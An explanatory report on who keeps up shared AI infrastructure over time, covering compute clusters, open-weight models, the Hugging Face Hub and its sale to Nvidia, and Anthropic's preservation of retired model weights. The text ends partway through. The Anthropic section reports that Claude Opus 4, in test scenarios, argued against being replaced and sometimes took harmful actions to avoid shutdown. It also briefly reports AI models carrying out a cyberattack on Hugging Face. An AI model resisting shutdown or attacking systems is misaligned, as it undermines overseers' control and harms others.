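# Who looks after compute and model weights in the long run: custodians, trusts and liability for shared AI infrastructure

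## What would it mean for AI infrastructure to have an owner with a lasting stake?

Shared AI infrastructure is the chips, data centres, published model files, hosting sites and core software that many independent organisations depend on. A hospital, a start-up and a university laboratory, for example, may all download the same published model from the same website and run it on chips that belong to someone else. Much of this infrastructure may stay in use after the firm that supplied it has closed or the grant that paid for it has run out. Someone then has to keep it safe and working, and someone has to answer for the harm it does. The owner of an ordinary asset usually has a lasting stake in it, meaning a share in its later benefits and harms that is large and durable enough to affect decisions now. The remedies under discussion for shared infrastructure are named custodians, trusts, and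 liability rules that still apply after a firm has closed, and each is meant to provide such a stake.

Two invented cases show what can be missing when AI infrastructure has no owner with a lasting stake. In one, a small firm trains a language model and publishes it for anyone to download. Clinics, software companies and hobbyists build on it. Three years later the firm runs out of money and closes. A year after that, a researcher finds that a certain phrasing makes the model recommend dangerous drug doses, and she looks for someone to report it to.

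In the other case, a university wins a five-year grant for a cluster, a set of AI chips wired together to work as one machine. The grant covers the chips, floor space in a commercial data centre, electricity and two engineers. Forty research groups come to depend on the cluster. In the sixth year the chips still work and the groups still want them, but no budget covers the electricity.

### How weights differ from compute

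The firm in the first case published its model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, explains that a large model has billions of these numbers. The source code fixes the model's structure, but the weights largely determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer has published the weights for download, whether or not it also published the data and code. Closed weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers can use the model only as a service.

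Compute means AI chips and the data centres, power and staff that keep them running. Power can be hard to get. Nobel and colleagues report waits of five to seven years for a new grid connection in some regions.

Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, and every copy is as good as the original. Weights do not wear out, and one person's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else. Chips are the opposite. While one research group is using its hour on the cluster, no other group can use that time. Chips also age and fail, and newer ones do the same work with less electricity, so even a working cluster becomes expensive to run compared with its replacement.

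A cluster therefore stops running when nobody pays for it, while published weights remain usable wherever people have copied them, even if nobody looks after them. Nobel and colleagues point out that once a developer has released weights, it cannot patch the copies, enforce safeguards on them or prevent harmful uses. Even if the firm in the first case had survived, it could only have published a corrected version and hoped that people switched.

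Weights still need some upkeep. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that copying content does not diminish it, but that hosting it, documenting it, defending its licence and tracking its origin all take labour and money. Weights also depend on compute. A published model that runs only on a few proprietary clusters is open to hardly anyone except the people who can get time on them.

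### Five things that ownership usually joins

A farmer who owns a tractor has the papers for it, keeps it in her barn, decides who drives it and is responsible for repairs. If it injures someone through her carelessness, that person can sue her. Because one person holds all these roles, nobody needs to distinguish between them.

The economist Harold Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, describes a sale as the transfer of a bundle of rights rather than a thing. For AI infrastructure, it helps to split the bundle into legal title, possession and practical control, and to consider two burdens alongside them: the duty to maintain and liability for harm. This is a working division, not a legal doctrine. The table applies it to the two invented cases after the firm has closed and the grant has ended.

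| Element | The published weights | The university cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title: the right to sell, license or give away the asset | Whoever takes over the closed firm's remaining property, if anyone wants it | The university |
| Possession: having the machine, or a copy of the file | The hosting site and everyone who downloaded the model | The commercial data centre where the chips stand |
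| Practical control: deciding in fact who uses the asset, how, and when it stops | Each holder over their own copy, and nobody over all the copies | The two engineers with the administrator passwords, until their contracts end |
| Duty to maintain: an obligation that someone else can enforce | Nobody, since the licence promised no support | Nobody, since the university owed this duty to the funder for five years only |
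| Liability for harm: having to compensate the injured | On paper the firm, which has no money left, and perhaps a clinic that used the model | The university, and perhaps a research group that misused the machine |

Legal title to model weights is worth little without possession and control, but it still has some value because a licence can leave the developer some control after publication. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, one of the examples in Nobel and colleagues, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence, and an accompanying policy lists forbidden uses. These terms have force only while somebody holds the title and cares enough to enforce them in court.

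Splitting the bundle isn't necessarily a problem. In commercial computing, a few companies own the hardware and many more rent time on it, with intermediaries setting the prices, priorities and terms. That arrangement can work for years because contracts specify who repairs what and the rent pays for the repairs. The invented cases go wrong because the people with the power to act owe nobody any upkeep, and the body that might owe compensation has either closed or lost the budget that let it act.

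Two kinds of body could take on part of the bundle. A custodian holds an asset and must keep it intact and secure, whether or not it owns it. A national library that agreed to store the closed firm's weights would be a custodian. A steward has a continuing duty to maintain an asset for the people who rely on it. A group that took on the job of collecting reports of faults in the model, publishing warnings and keeping its software working would be a steward, and it could do all of that without holding title. ("Open-source software steward" is also a defined term in EU law, with a narrower meaning.)

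### Why an owner looks ahead

Economists have a general argument for why somebody should hold the whole bundle, or most of it. Demsetz argued that private property develops when the gains from making people bear the effects of their own actions exceed the cost of arranging it. His main example, drawn from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock, is hunting around Quebec. Before the fur trade, families hunted freely. Each successful hunt left less game for the next hunter, but the loss was too small for anyone to bother about. The trade raised both the value of furs and the scale of hunting, and by the early eighteenth century families were marking out territories. No such territories appeared on the southwestern plains, where the animals had less commercial value and wandered over wide tracts, so fencing off land would have cost more than it was worth.

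In Demsetz's theory, someone who owns land outright wants to maximise its present value, so he has to weigh next year's crop against the crops of later decades, including those after his death. He has a reason to care about years he will never see because a buyer will pay him today for soil that will still be fertile then. Demsetz calls such an owner a broker between the claims of the present and the future. When everyone has the right to use the land, no one plays this role. A person who paid the others to farm less intensively would gain nothing he could sell, and future generations "have no living agent to place their claims on the market."

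The broker has a motive to maintain the asset because he is its residual claimant, the party who keeps what it yields after all other claims are paid. He therefore gains from good upkeep and loses from neglect. The university cluster has no residual claimant. Its hours were given away under the grant, so an engineer who kept the cooling system running through a sixth year would create no surplus for herself or anyone else to keep.

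The residual claimant does not have to run the asset. Fama and Jensen (1983) studied organisations in which some people make the decisions and others bear the financial risk. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, they argued that this separation survives partly because specialists do each job better, and partly because the people who propose and carry out decisions are not the ones who approve and monitor them. By the same reasoning, a custodian of AI infrastructure could leave daily operation to hired engineers, provided that somebody with a reason to care checks their work.

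In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) described what happens when a shared resource has no owner. Each herdsman on an open pasture considers adding one more animal. He would receive all the proceeds of its sale, a gain of nearly +1. The overgrazing does about as much harm in total, but all the herdsmen share it, so his part is only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, the others reason the same way, and together they ruin the pasture. A cluster that offers free hours has the same structure, because the group that submits one more job gets the whole benefit while all forty groups share the delay and wear.

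Hardin also described the reverse of the pasture, in which people put something harmful into a commons instead of taking something out. Weights fit this case rather than the pasture, since use does not deplete them. A factory's share of the damage from its waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning the waste before release. A firm deciding whether to spend another six months on safety tests before it publishes a model faces a similar trade-off, because it pays for all of the tests while strangers bear most of the harm the tests would have prevented.

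The remedy depends on the resource. Private property, or something like it, can protect a pasture, but air and flowing water are hard to fence, so Hardin turned to laws and taxes that make treating waste cheaper than dumping it. He added that ordinary ideas of property may even encourage pollution, because a man who owns a factory and half the stream beside it thinks he has a right to muddy the water. Demsetz had more faith in ownership, but he too accepted that a landowner who builds a dam has no direct reason to consider the lower water level on his neighbour's land.

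He expected private owners to settle many such disputes by bargaining, and explained why bargaining fails on common land. A farmer there can pay an engineer to stop building a dam, but the engineer can't promise that another engineer won't start one. Published weights have an acute version of this problem. The researcher who found the dangerous doses might persuade one website to withdraw the model, but every other copy would remain.

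A group of users could also manage a shared resource, instead of a single owner or a government. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose work Garrido-Merchán summarises, showed that Hardin's pasture was open to anyone, whereas many real shared resources have a defined group of users who set and enforce their own rules. Some of these irrigation systems, fisheries and alpine pastures have lasted for centuries, and Ostrom drew design principles for durable shared management from them.

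### A simple measure of a stake

The argument so far says that a stake should be large and should last. A short formula puts the two together:

**stake = s × (q / (1 + r))^t**

Here *s* is the share of a later harm or benefit that falls on the holder, *q* is the holder's chance of surviving each year, *r* is its yearly discount rate (how much less it values a dollar next year than a dollar now), and *t* is the number of years ahead. The holder feels the effect only if it still exists after *t* years, which has probability *q* to the power *t*. It also discounts the effect by a factor of 1/(1 + *r*) for each year. The result is the fraction of the future effect that a self-interested holder counts today.

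A young firm would bear all of a $1 billion harm 15 years from now if it still existed (*s* = 1). If it has a 10 percent chance of closing in any year (*q* = 0.9) and discounts at 10 percent (*r* = 0.10), it treats the harm as a cost of about $49 million today and would not willingly spend more than that to prevent it. For a permanent body that would also bear all of the harm but discounts at 2 percent (*q* = 1, *r* = 0.02), the figure is about $743 million. If *s* = 0, the figure is zero, however long the body lasts and however patient it is. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real firm or foundation.

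For the young firm, the risk of not surviving and the discounting of future harm matter about equally. The firm has about a 21 percent chance of lasting 15 years, and discounting alone would cut the harm to about 24 percent of its size. If the firm were certain to survive but kept the same discount rate, its stake would rise only to about $239 million. A remedy that only keeps an institution alive therefore leaves most of the gap open.

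The formula also leaves out the owner's ability to sell. An owner who can sell has a reason to care about benefits that will come after his death, as the landowner did, because a buyer will pay for them now. This incentive works poorly in the two invented cases, because the firm gave away copies of its product and the university gave away its hours. It works even worse for harms, because a seller who can escape responsibility for future victims by selling the asset has no reason to take them into account.

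For the same reason, *s* can have two different values for one holder. A company that keeps its weights closed may collect nearly all of the profit from them but bear only a small part of the damage they do to outsiders. Limited liability, which Demsetz explains as a way of drawing wealthy investors into large companies, widens this gap. It caps a shareholder's loss at the price of the shares, so if a harm is greater than the firm can pay, the victims bear part of it. An owner can therefore have a strong reason to keep a model running for decades but almost no reason to make it safe.

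### Whether published weights need a keeper

Some people would say these concerns are excessive because the files will soon be obsolete. Newer models overtake many existing ones within months. Nobel and colleagues cite a late 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best models of any kind by about three months on average, so a user who loses one good model can soon find another. Even a fragile holder has a fairly large stake over such short periods. The young firm in the example above would count a harm one year away at 82 percent of its size, and a harm two years away at 67 percent.

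An asset that anyone may copy may not need a single keeper to preserve it. If 20 people hold copies, and each independently has only an even chance of keeping theirs for a decade, the chance that every copy disappears is about one in a million. In a later encyclopedia article for Econlib, Hardin limited his claim to commons that nobody manages, and allowed that even these can work well when the goods are not scarce. Early American frontiersmen killed as much game as they liked without endangering the supply, because the animals multiplied as fast as people needed them, and files can be copied faster than animals multiply.

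This argument is persuasive about keeping the file in existence, as long as the copies are independent and do not all sit on the same website. It is much weaker about faults. More copies mean more people with possession and control, but they put nobody under a duty to issue a warning, and each copy is one more place where the flaw persists. A newer model also does not disable an older one. A clinic that has built the old model into its software may put off the expense of changing it, and a person with bad intentions may prefer a model that lacks later safeguards. A model may be useful for only a year or two but capable of harm for much longer, so the right value of *t* depends on which of these periods is in question.

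None of this helps the university, because nobody can copy a chip and the cluster's hours are scarce. The small number of users might help. In the same article, Hardin noted that Hutterite religious colonies manage to share work and goods by shame alone until they approach about 150 people. Forty research groups may know one another well enough to ration the hours similarly, though they would still have to find the money for electricity and new chips.

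## Who looks after open-weight models and the hub that hosts them?

Most open-weight models reach their users through the Hub, the website of Hugging Face, a company that three French entrepreneurs founded in New York in 2016. The Hub stores the files, gives each model a page for documentation and discussion, and lets anyone search the collection. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the leading AI chipmaker Nvidia, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company. He put the Hub's size at more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Someone therefore has to look after both the individual models and the site where nearly everyone gets them.

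### What happens to a model after publication

Suppose a clinic's programmer downloaded the small firm's model, which later turned out to recommend dangerous drug doses. The file runs without contacting the firm, so the firm never learns that the clinic has it.

Many users then fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of their own examples. The clinic might use a few thousand of its letters to patients. Fine-tuning changes the weights slightly and produces a new file. Other users compress the model by storing each weight with less precision. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but only about 4 gigabytes at half a byte, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Someone then uploads the altered version under a new name, perhaps after merging it with another model, and the next person starts from that version.

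A fault can pass down this chain more easily than a repair can. In ordinary software, a repair may be a few changed lines that every project using the code can copy. A repaired model is a new set of weights, so anyone who fine-tuned the old one has to repeat the work. Often there is no repaired model. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) observe in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* that developers rarely update a model after release, because they would rather spend their limited compute on a better one.

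The table shows who could still act at each stage if the firm were in business.

| Stage | Who can repair the fault | Who can withdraw the copy | Who can warn users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original on the Hub | The firm, by publishing corrected weights | The firm or Hugging Face | The firm or Hugging Face on the model's page, and anyone in its discussion threads |
| A downloaded copy | The holder, if it has the skill and compute to retrain the model | The holder | Somebody inside the organisation, since outsiders seldom know it has the file |
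| A fine-tuned version | Whoever fine-tuned it, by repeating the work on corrected weights | Its holder, and the host if it is public | Whoever fine-tuned it, if they hear about the fault |
| A compressed version | Anyone who converts the corrected weights, which is cheap | Its holder, and the host if it is public | Whoever compressed it, if they hear about the fault |
| A re-upload under another name | The uploader, who may not have the skill | The uploader or the host | The uploader or the host, neither of whom may know where the file came from |

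Once the firm closes, nobody is left who knows how it trained the model. Hugging Face can still remove the original or put a notice on its page, but it cannot easily repair a model it did not make.

### Why a release is irreversible, and what removal achieves

Nobel and colleagues' point that a developer cannot patch released copies also applies to leaked weights. Miqu 1 70b, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, has one of the most persistent communities in Choksi and colleagues' data. So does OrangeMix, an image generator that one person made by merging other models. Its documentation warns that many of those models derive from leaked weights. Merging blends the leaked weights into the new model, so there is no separate leaked file to take back.

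Restricting access at the start does not prevent this either. Meta required users to accept the licence and hand over personal details before they could download Llama 3 from the Hub. In the discussion threads, Choksi and colleagues found complaints about this restriction from people whose requests had failed, and posts by others directing them to copies that someone had uploaded elsewhere.

Removing a model from the Hub still has some effect, mainly on people who are not trying to get around the removal. Many programs request a model by name, and Hugging Face's software library downloads it from a default address. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, noze's analysis of the deal, notes that this address is written into the library as a constant. After a removal, a machine that has already saved the file will keep working, but a newly started server that requests the model will get an error. The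 error affects even users who never read the model's page and could interrupt a clinic's service without notice, so a host should announce the removal date in advance.

Removal also ends the free hosting, so anyone who wants to keep distributing the model has to pay for storage and traffic, and new users have to find the new location. These obstacles probably won't stop someone set on misusing the model, but a student choosing a model for a project will probably pick a different one.

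If the host deletes the whole page, however, the documentation and any warnings on it disappear too, while the copies remain in use. Taking down the file and leaving the page up would be safer. Hugging Face staff already sometimes propose a "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag for models that produce content some people may find inappropriate, and the tag triggers a pop-up when someone opens the page. A similar pop-up could warn of a dangerous fault.

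Critics of gated downloads tend to overlook that collecting contact details lets a developer write to users when something goes wrong, much as a carmaker does for a recall. The contact list would miss everyone who used a re-uploaded copy, but most open-weight models have no list at all.

### How long people stay with a model

Even a good warning system needs people to notice faults and answer reports. Choksi and colleagues examined whether lasting communities form around models on the Hub. They collected records of 1,122,334 models from 247,838 authors, covering May 2022 to December 2024, and counted the activity on each model's Community tab, which contains discussion threads and pull requests (proposed changes to a model's files or documentation). Only 94,997 models, or 8.5 percent, had any activity there.

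On average, activity on a model lasted 43 days and involved just under two participants. That duration includes stray comments from single users and bots, so real discussion was probably shorter. Even among models with at least 100 days of activity, the average weekly count fell steeply for about 50 days after the first activity and then stayed low.

Popularity did not help models stay active, although popular open-source software projects usually last longer. For models with at least ten contributors, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every week is busier than the ones before it and −1 if every week is quieter. Models with more than 100 contributors consistently scored below −0.3, a moderate to strong decline.

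Users had moved on to newer releases but had not left the Hub, which received 769 percent more comments and 1,410 percent more new models in the last three months of the data than in the first three. Among models adapted for Apple's chips, for example, activity jumped to each new release and nearly stopped on the previous one. Choksi and colleagues call such communities nomadic.

These figures measure discussion, not use. A speech-recognition model can run inside a product for years without anyone posting about it. Some groups also talk elsewhere, such as EleutherAI, whose large volunteer community mostly uses the chat service Discord. So the study shows that public attention to a typical model ends within weeks, but not how long people go on using it. The danger for maintenance is a model that stays in use long after the discussion ends. The researcher who discovered the dangerous doses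 four years after release could still post a warning on the model's page, but the people using the model might no longer read it.

A few communities did last. To find them, the researchers added up the number of different contributors in each week, so that ten people who returned for ten weeks counted for more than 50 people who came once. They then looked closely at four models near the top of the ranking:

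- Geneformer, which analyses gene activity, had a maintainer who represented a consortium of researchers and answered users' requests for code and data. Outsiders contributed substantial technical changes, which is unusual on the Hub.
- Whisper-large-v2, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, had a regular helper. A single Hugging Face employee wrote 29 percent of the comments, many of them answers to technical questions.
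- OrangeMix attracted people who made anime pictures and exchanged techniques for doing so.
- Llama 3 kept people talking partly because they were angry about the gate.

Licence terms do not explain why these four lasted, since Whisper and Geneformer have permissive licences and the other two restrict use. Geneformer and Whisper had someone who kept answering questions, and Geneformer and OrangeMix each met a specific need that newer general models did not immediately meet. Four cases cannot establish a cause, especially since the researchers chose them to illustrate different kinds of openness. A lively community may do as much to keep a maintainer interested as the maintainer does to keep the community lively.

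The person who helped with OpenAI's Whisper worked for Hugging Face, which hosts the model. Hugging Face was doing some of the upkeep on another company's product, though no rule required it to.

Many of the altered versions come from individuals with even less reason to stay. Eric Hartford, who makes an open-weight model called Dolphin, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, that he would be rich if he had a dollar for every download, and that Hugging Face had never found a way for creators to earn money from their models. He is not a residual claimant in the sense used in the first section. If someone reports a fault in Dolphin, he might correct it to protect his reputation or out of goodwill, but at his own expense. An earlier survey by Pepe and colleagues, which Choksi and colleagues cite, found that only 31 percent of models specified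 a licence and 18 percent documented possible biases, which suggests that creators skimp on even much easier tasks.

### How the Hub came to be for sale

Most models have no lasting keeper of their own, so much depends on the host. Hugging Face has always been a commercial company with investors. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company raised $395 million in all, including $235 million in a 2023 round that valued it at $4.5 billion. Nvidia took part in that round.

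In 2025 Nvidia offered to invest a further $500 million in Hugging Face at a valuation of $7 billion, and the company turned it down, according to a Financial Times report that Forlini summarises. The investment would have given Nvidia roughly 7 percent of the company and made it the largest minority shareholder. The founders reportedly refused because they wanted the platform to stay independent. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, has not confirmed the offer and told reporters that press accounts of the company's fundraising can be "quite far from reality."

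Hugging Face took on more shared software in February 2026, when the project behind ggml and llama.cpp joined it. Llama.cpp is a free program that lets people run compressed open-weight models on ordinary computers instead of renting a data centre, and ggml is the library that does its calculations. In a post on Hugging Face, one llama.cpp contributor recalls being approached by the company's chief technology officer in mid-2024. The contributor joined the staff that August and later overhauled llama.cpp's support for models that handle more than text. So Hugging Face had been paying for part of the program's development for well over a year before the project joined.

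In July 2026, Huang published a letter urging the US government not to place undue limits on open-weight models, and Delangue's Hugging Face was among the 25 companies that signed it. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Huang writes that Delangue came to him while considering the company's future.

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's investors and up to about $1 billion, in Nvidia shares, to employees who join Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Delangue said Hugging Face had turned down many earlier offers, and that over the summer he had become convinced Nvidia was the right home for it.

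The founders' wish for independence protected the Hub for about a year after the reported refusal, but they were free to change their minds, and the users had no say in the sale. Refusing Nvidia again would not have given the Hub a permanent neutral custodian either. Investors who put $395 million into a start-up normally expect to sell their shares at some point, so some kind of sale was always likely.

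The deal has not closed. Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval. On 28 October 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed Reuters' report that the US Justice Department was asking about the deal's effect on competition. The full Reuters story, which NDTV published as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said officials had asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI." The questions came alongside a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to no action.

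Huang then resigned. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) describes the resulting doubts about whether Nvidia would keep to its open-source plans under its interim chief executive, Colette Kress. On 12 November, Delangue promised that Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI whoever led Nvidia. Nvidia announced Huang's return as chief executive on 23 November. Stanciuc's *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (2026) reports that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate him and said that input from the US government had left it confident he posed no national security risk.

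### What Nvidia has promised

In his September post, Huang promises that Hugging Face will remain open to the whole AI industry and keep supporting open models from every developer. He also says that developers will choose their own models, software, cloud companies and chips, and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips to build on the Hub or deploy a model through it.

The post sets neither an end date nor a minimum period for these commitments. It names no outside body to check them and no remedy for a developer who thinks Nvidia has broken them. It does not promise that free hosting will continue or cover how the Hub ranks search results. noze points out that the commitments are statements in a blog post. The man who signed the post was out of office for part of November, and nothing in it would have obliged a successor to honour them.

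Even if Nvidia keeps its word, it could favour its own products. Hartford worries about Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, which he calls the gatekeeper for model releases. He thinks the library has favoured Nvidia so far only because so many people use Nvidia's chips, and that ownership will give its maintainers a reason to favour Nvidia more. Suppose a new model ran well on Nvidia chips on release day but took three months to run well on a competitor's. Nvidia would have kept its promise, since nobody was forced to use its chips, but many developers would already have chosen which chips to use.

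Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, shows how a binding condition differs from a promise. China's competition authority attached seven conditions when it approved the purchase, which Nvidia completed in 2020. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China*, the authority opened an investigation in December 2024 and made a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had violated the conditions. Nvidia has said the findings relate to its compliance with US export controls.

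So more than four years after the purchase, an outside body could still hold Nvidia accountable, though that body was also pursuing its own government's interests and had kept two of the seven conditions secret. A regulator's conditions last longer than a blog post, but they protect users only if the regulator wrote them to do so. The Justice Department could seek binding terms on neutral access to the Hub before the deal closes, but it has not said whether it will.

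### Whether users could leave and take the software with them

Supporters of open-source software argue that owners have a reason to behave even without a regulator, because they will lose their users if they treat them badly. Anyone may fork an open-source project, which means copying the code and continuing it separately. Choksi and colleagues mention the office software OpenOffice, whose community moved as a whole to a fork called LibreOffice.

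How much protection this gives depends on the cost of leaving and on how long the software will be useful. Suppose that the owner's bad terms cost the users *B* dollars a year, that maintaining a fork would cost *m* dollars a year, that moving to it would cost *F* dollars once, and that they would go on using it for *T* years. If the users can act together, a fork pays when

**B > m + F / T**

The owner can therefore impose costs of up to *m* + *F*/*T* a year before users gain by leaving. Suppose a fork costs $100,000 a year to maintain (*m*) and $400,000 to move to (*F*). The limit is $140,000 a year if users expect to need the software for ten years (*T*), and $500,000 if they need it for only one. In practice the limit is higher, because users have to organise themselves, and whoever starts the fork bears most of the early cost while everyone shares the benefit.

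For a single model, *T* is usually short. Choksi and colleagues doubt that forks will ever give users of open models the power they give users of ordinary software, because the community has generally moved to another model before anyone could organise a fork. Users' ability to switch so easily puts some pressure on the people who make models, but very little on the Hub, which usually hosts both the old model and the new one.

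The argument works better for Slurm, a scheduler that decides which jobs run on which machines in a cluster. Nvidia bought SchedMD, the company that maintained Slurm, in December 2025. AI specialists worried about their access to the software, which also helps run supercomputers relevant to national security, and Nvidia promised continued open access and support. The Justice Department has examined that purchase too, according to NDTV.

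A university that runs Slurm has the program on its own machines, where it will keep working whatever Nvidia decides. The university may need a scheduler for many years, so *T* is long. Moving to a fork would take little work at first, because the fork would start out identical to the original. The difficulty is *m*, because each new generation of chips and each security flaw requires work from people who know the code well, and many of them came to Nvidia with SchedMD. A fork would have to hire some of them back or train others. A group of national laboratories and large universities could probably afford that, and Nvidia presumably knows it.

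The Hub is harder to replace because it is a service as well as a collection of code. Other hosts could copy the open-source libraries and any weights whose licences allow redistribution. They could not so easily copy what makes people use the site:

- **Money for storage and traffic.** A million downloads of a 16-gigabyte model come to 16 petabytes. At an assumed price of one cent per gigabyte, that is $160,000 for one popular model.
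- **Search ranking.** The Hub can sort millions of models partly because it has records of what people download and like. A new site would start without them.
- **Accounts.** Users have logins, private files and permission to download gated models, and a new site would have to arrange all of these again.
- **The default address.** A developer can edit the setting that sends programs to the Hub, but thousands of other developers would have to do the same.
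- **Maintainers.** Nvidia has set aside up to $1 billion, almost 8 percent of the price, for employees who make the move. That gives some idea of what it thinks they are worth.

An archive would be much easier to build than a full replacement. Research by Osborne and colleagues, cited by Choksi and colleagues, found that less than 1 percent of models accounted for most downloads and likes. One percent of today's 3 million models is 30,000. At 16 gigabytes each, they would fill 480 terabytes, which would cost under $10,000 a month to store, assuming a rate of two cents per gigabyte per month. A foundation or a national library could afford that. The archive would preserve the most popular files, but it would do little to stop an owner of the Hub from skewing its search results, because developers would still go there to find new models.

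So the right to fork limits what Nvidia can do with Slurm much more than what it can do with the Hub. The right protects users least against small changes. High download fees would give users an obvious reason to leave together, but if Nvidia made competing chips slightly less convenient to use each year, no single change would be worth the trouble of moving.

### Nvidia's reasons to look after the Hub

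Nvidia can reply that, unlike Hugging Face's earlier investors, it has a reason to keep open models in wide use for decades. Several of its largest customers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, are designing their own chips, and Forlini writes that Nvidia sees open-weight models as an important future source of revenue. Hospitals and factories that run open models need chips, and at present those are often Nvidia's. Nvidia could lose money on the Hub every year and still make a profit overall if free models led to enough hardware sales.

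Nvidia's spending is consistent with this. Huang says that Nvidia has published more than 500 models and 250 datasets on the Hub, more than any other contributor, and Mint reports a $6 billion deal in August 2026 with the start-up Poolside to support open AI in the United States. Nvidia is also far less likely than a start-up to run out of money. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), an S&P Global analyst says that Hugging Face probably "needs deeper pockets to scale." Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* reports that Delangue said on a press call that Hugging Face could think about the next ten years with Nvidia's support.

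This is a lasting stake in the sense of the first section, and probably a large one. Nvidia would be more likely to keep the Hub running until 2035 than a start-up that depends on its next round of funding. But its stake is in people using open models on its own chips. It gains little or nothing when a developer downloads a model and runs it on a competitor's hardware, so it has less reason to make that easy. Its interests could also change, since it has backed OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, and it may not always favour open ones.

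Nvidia's stake in safety is weaker still. It earns money from a clinic that runs the faulty dosing model on its chips, while the patients bear most of the harm. Nvidia does have reason to fear a disaster bad enough to turn the US government against open models, since new restrictions would reduce its sales. That gives it a motive to remove a model that makes headlines, but much less reason to pay someone to read fault reports on the other 3 million.

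## What happens to a company's closed weights when a model is retired or the company fails?

A developer that keeps its weights closed can correct a fault for every user at once or switch the model off, but it is also usually the only holder of the file. If the small firm in the first section had kept its weights closed, the model that recommended dangerous drug doses would have gone offline when the firm stopped paying for servers. That would have protected patients, but the clinics would have lost the service, and no researcher could have studied the model afterward to find out why it failed. What remains of a closed model depends on what its developer chooses to keep and, if the developer goes bankrupt, on who buys the file.

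### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

Developers regularly retire models, meaning they stop offering them to customers once newer ones are ready. Customers usually have no right to insist that the developer keep the old weights. But in November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep weights for at least the lifetime of the company. The promise covers every model it has released publicly and every model it puts to significant internal use from then on.

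Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers need old models to compare with new ones. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement, and when it had no other option it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid shutdown. Anthropic hopes models will find retirement less alarming if their weights are not deleted. The last reason, which the company calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic therefore also interviews each model it retires and keeps the transcript with the weights, though it has not committed to acting on the model's requests.

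Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use it, and developers can request access through the API, which other companies' software uses to send questions to a model. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for every model.

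Storing the weights serves some of these reasons better than others. Users and researchers need a running model, so preservation helps them only if someone loads the weights onto chips again. The welfare reason is the most doubtful. *Model weight preservation*, a philosophical essay that welcomes the promise as a precedent, compares weights with DNA. If someone stored a person's DNA and later created a new human from it, the first person would not have survived. Weights differ from DNA because they encode psychology, but the essay argues that a person would not survive just because a psychological double existed in a distant galaxy. If a model reasoned this way, an archived file would do little to reassure it, which weakens the safety reason too.

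There is no clear sign that another leading laboratory has made an equivalent promise. In November 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs" in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, though this was his impression and not a survey. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 after users protested against its removal, as the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls in *On model weight preservation*, but that was not a standing commitment. Other companies may well keep their old weights without announcing it, because storage is so cheap.

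### Storing a model and serving it

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Storing it costs $480 a year at two cents per gigabyte per month, the rate assumed for the archive in the previous section. To answer questions, though, the model has to be loaded into the memory of AI chips, and it needs at least 25 chips if each holds 80 gigabytes. Renting 25 chips at an assumed $2 per chip per hour costs $438,000 a year, about 900 times as much as storage, even if nobody uses the model.

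Millions of users share the cost of keeping a popular model available, but a retired one may have only a few hundred. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Mowshowitz adds that engineers have to keep each old model compatible with changing systems. A developer could save money by loading an old model only when somebody asks for it, but users would have to wait a long time. These constraints explain why Anthropic could promise storage for all its released models but continued access for only one.

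### How outsiders could check that the weights still exist

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it is keeping its promise. A laboratory could delete an old model, by mistake or to save trouble, without anyone noticing. A proposal called proof of retention would let outsiders check without ever receiving a copy. It relies on a cryptographic method that Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, for people who store files with a company they do not trust. Applied to model weights, it would work as follows:

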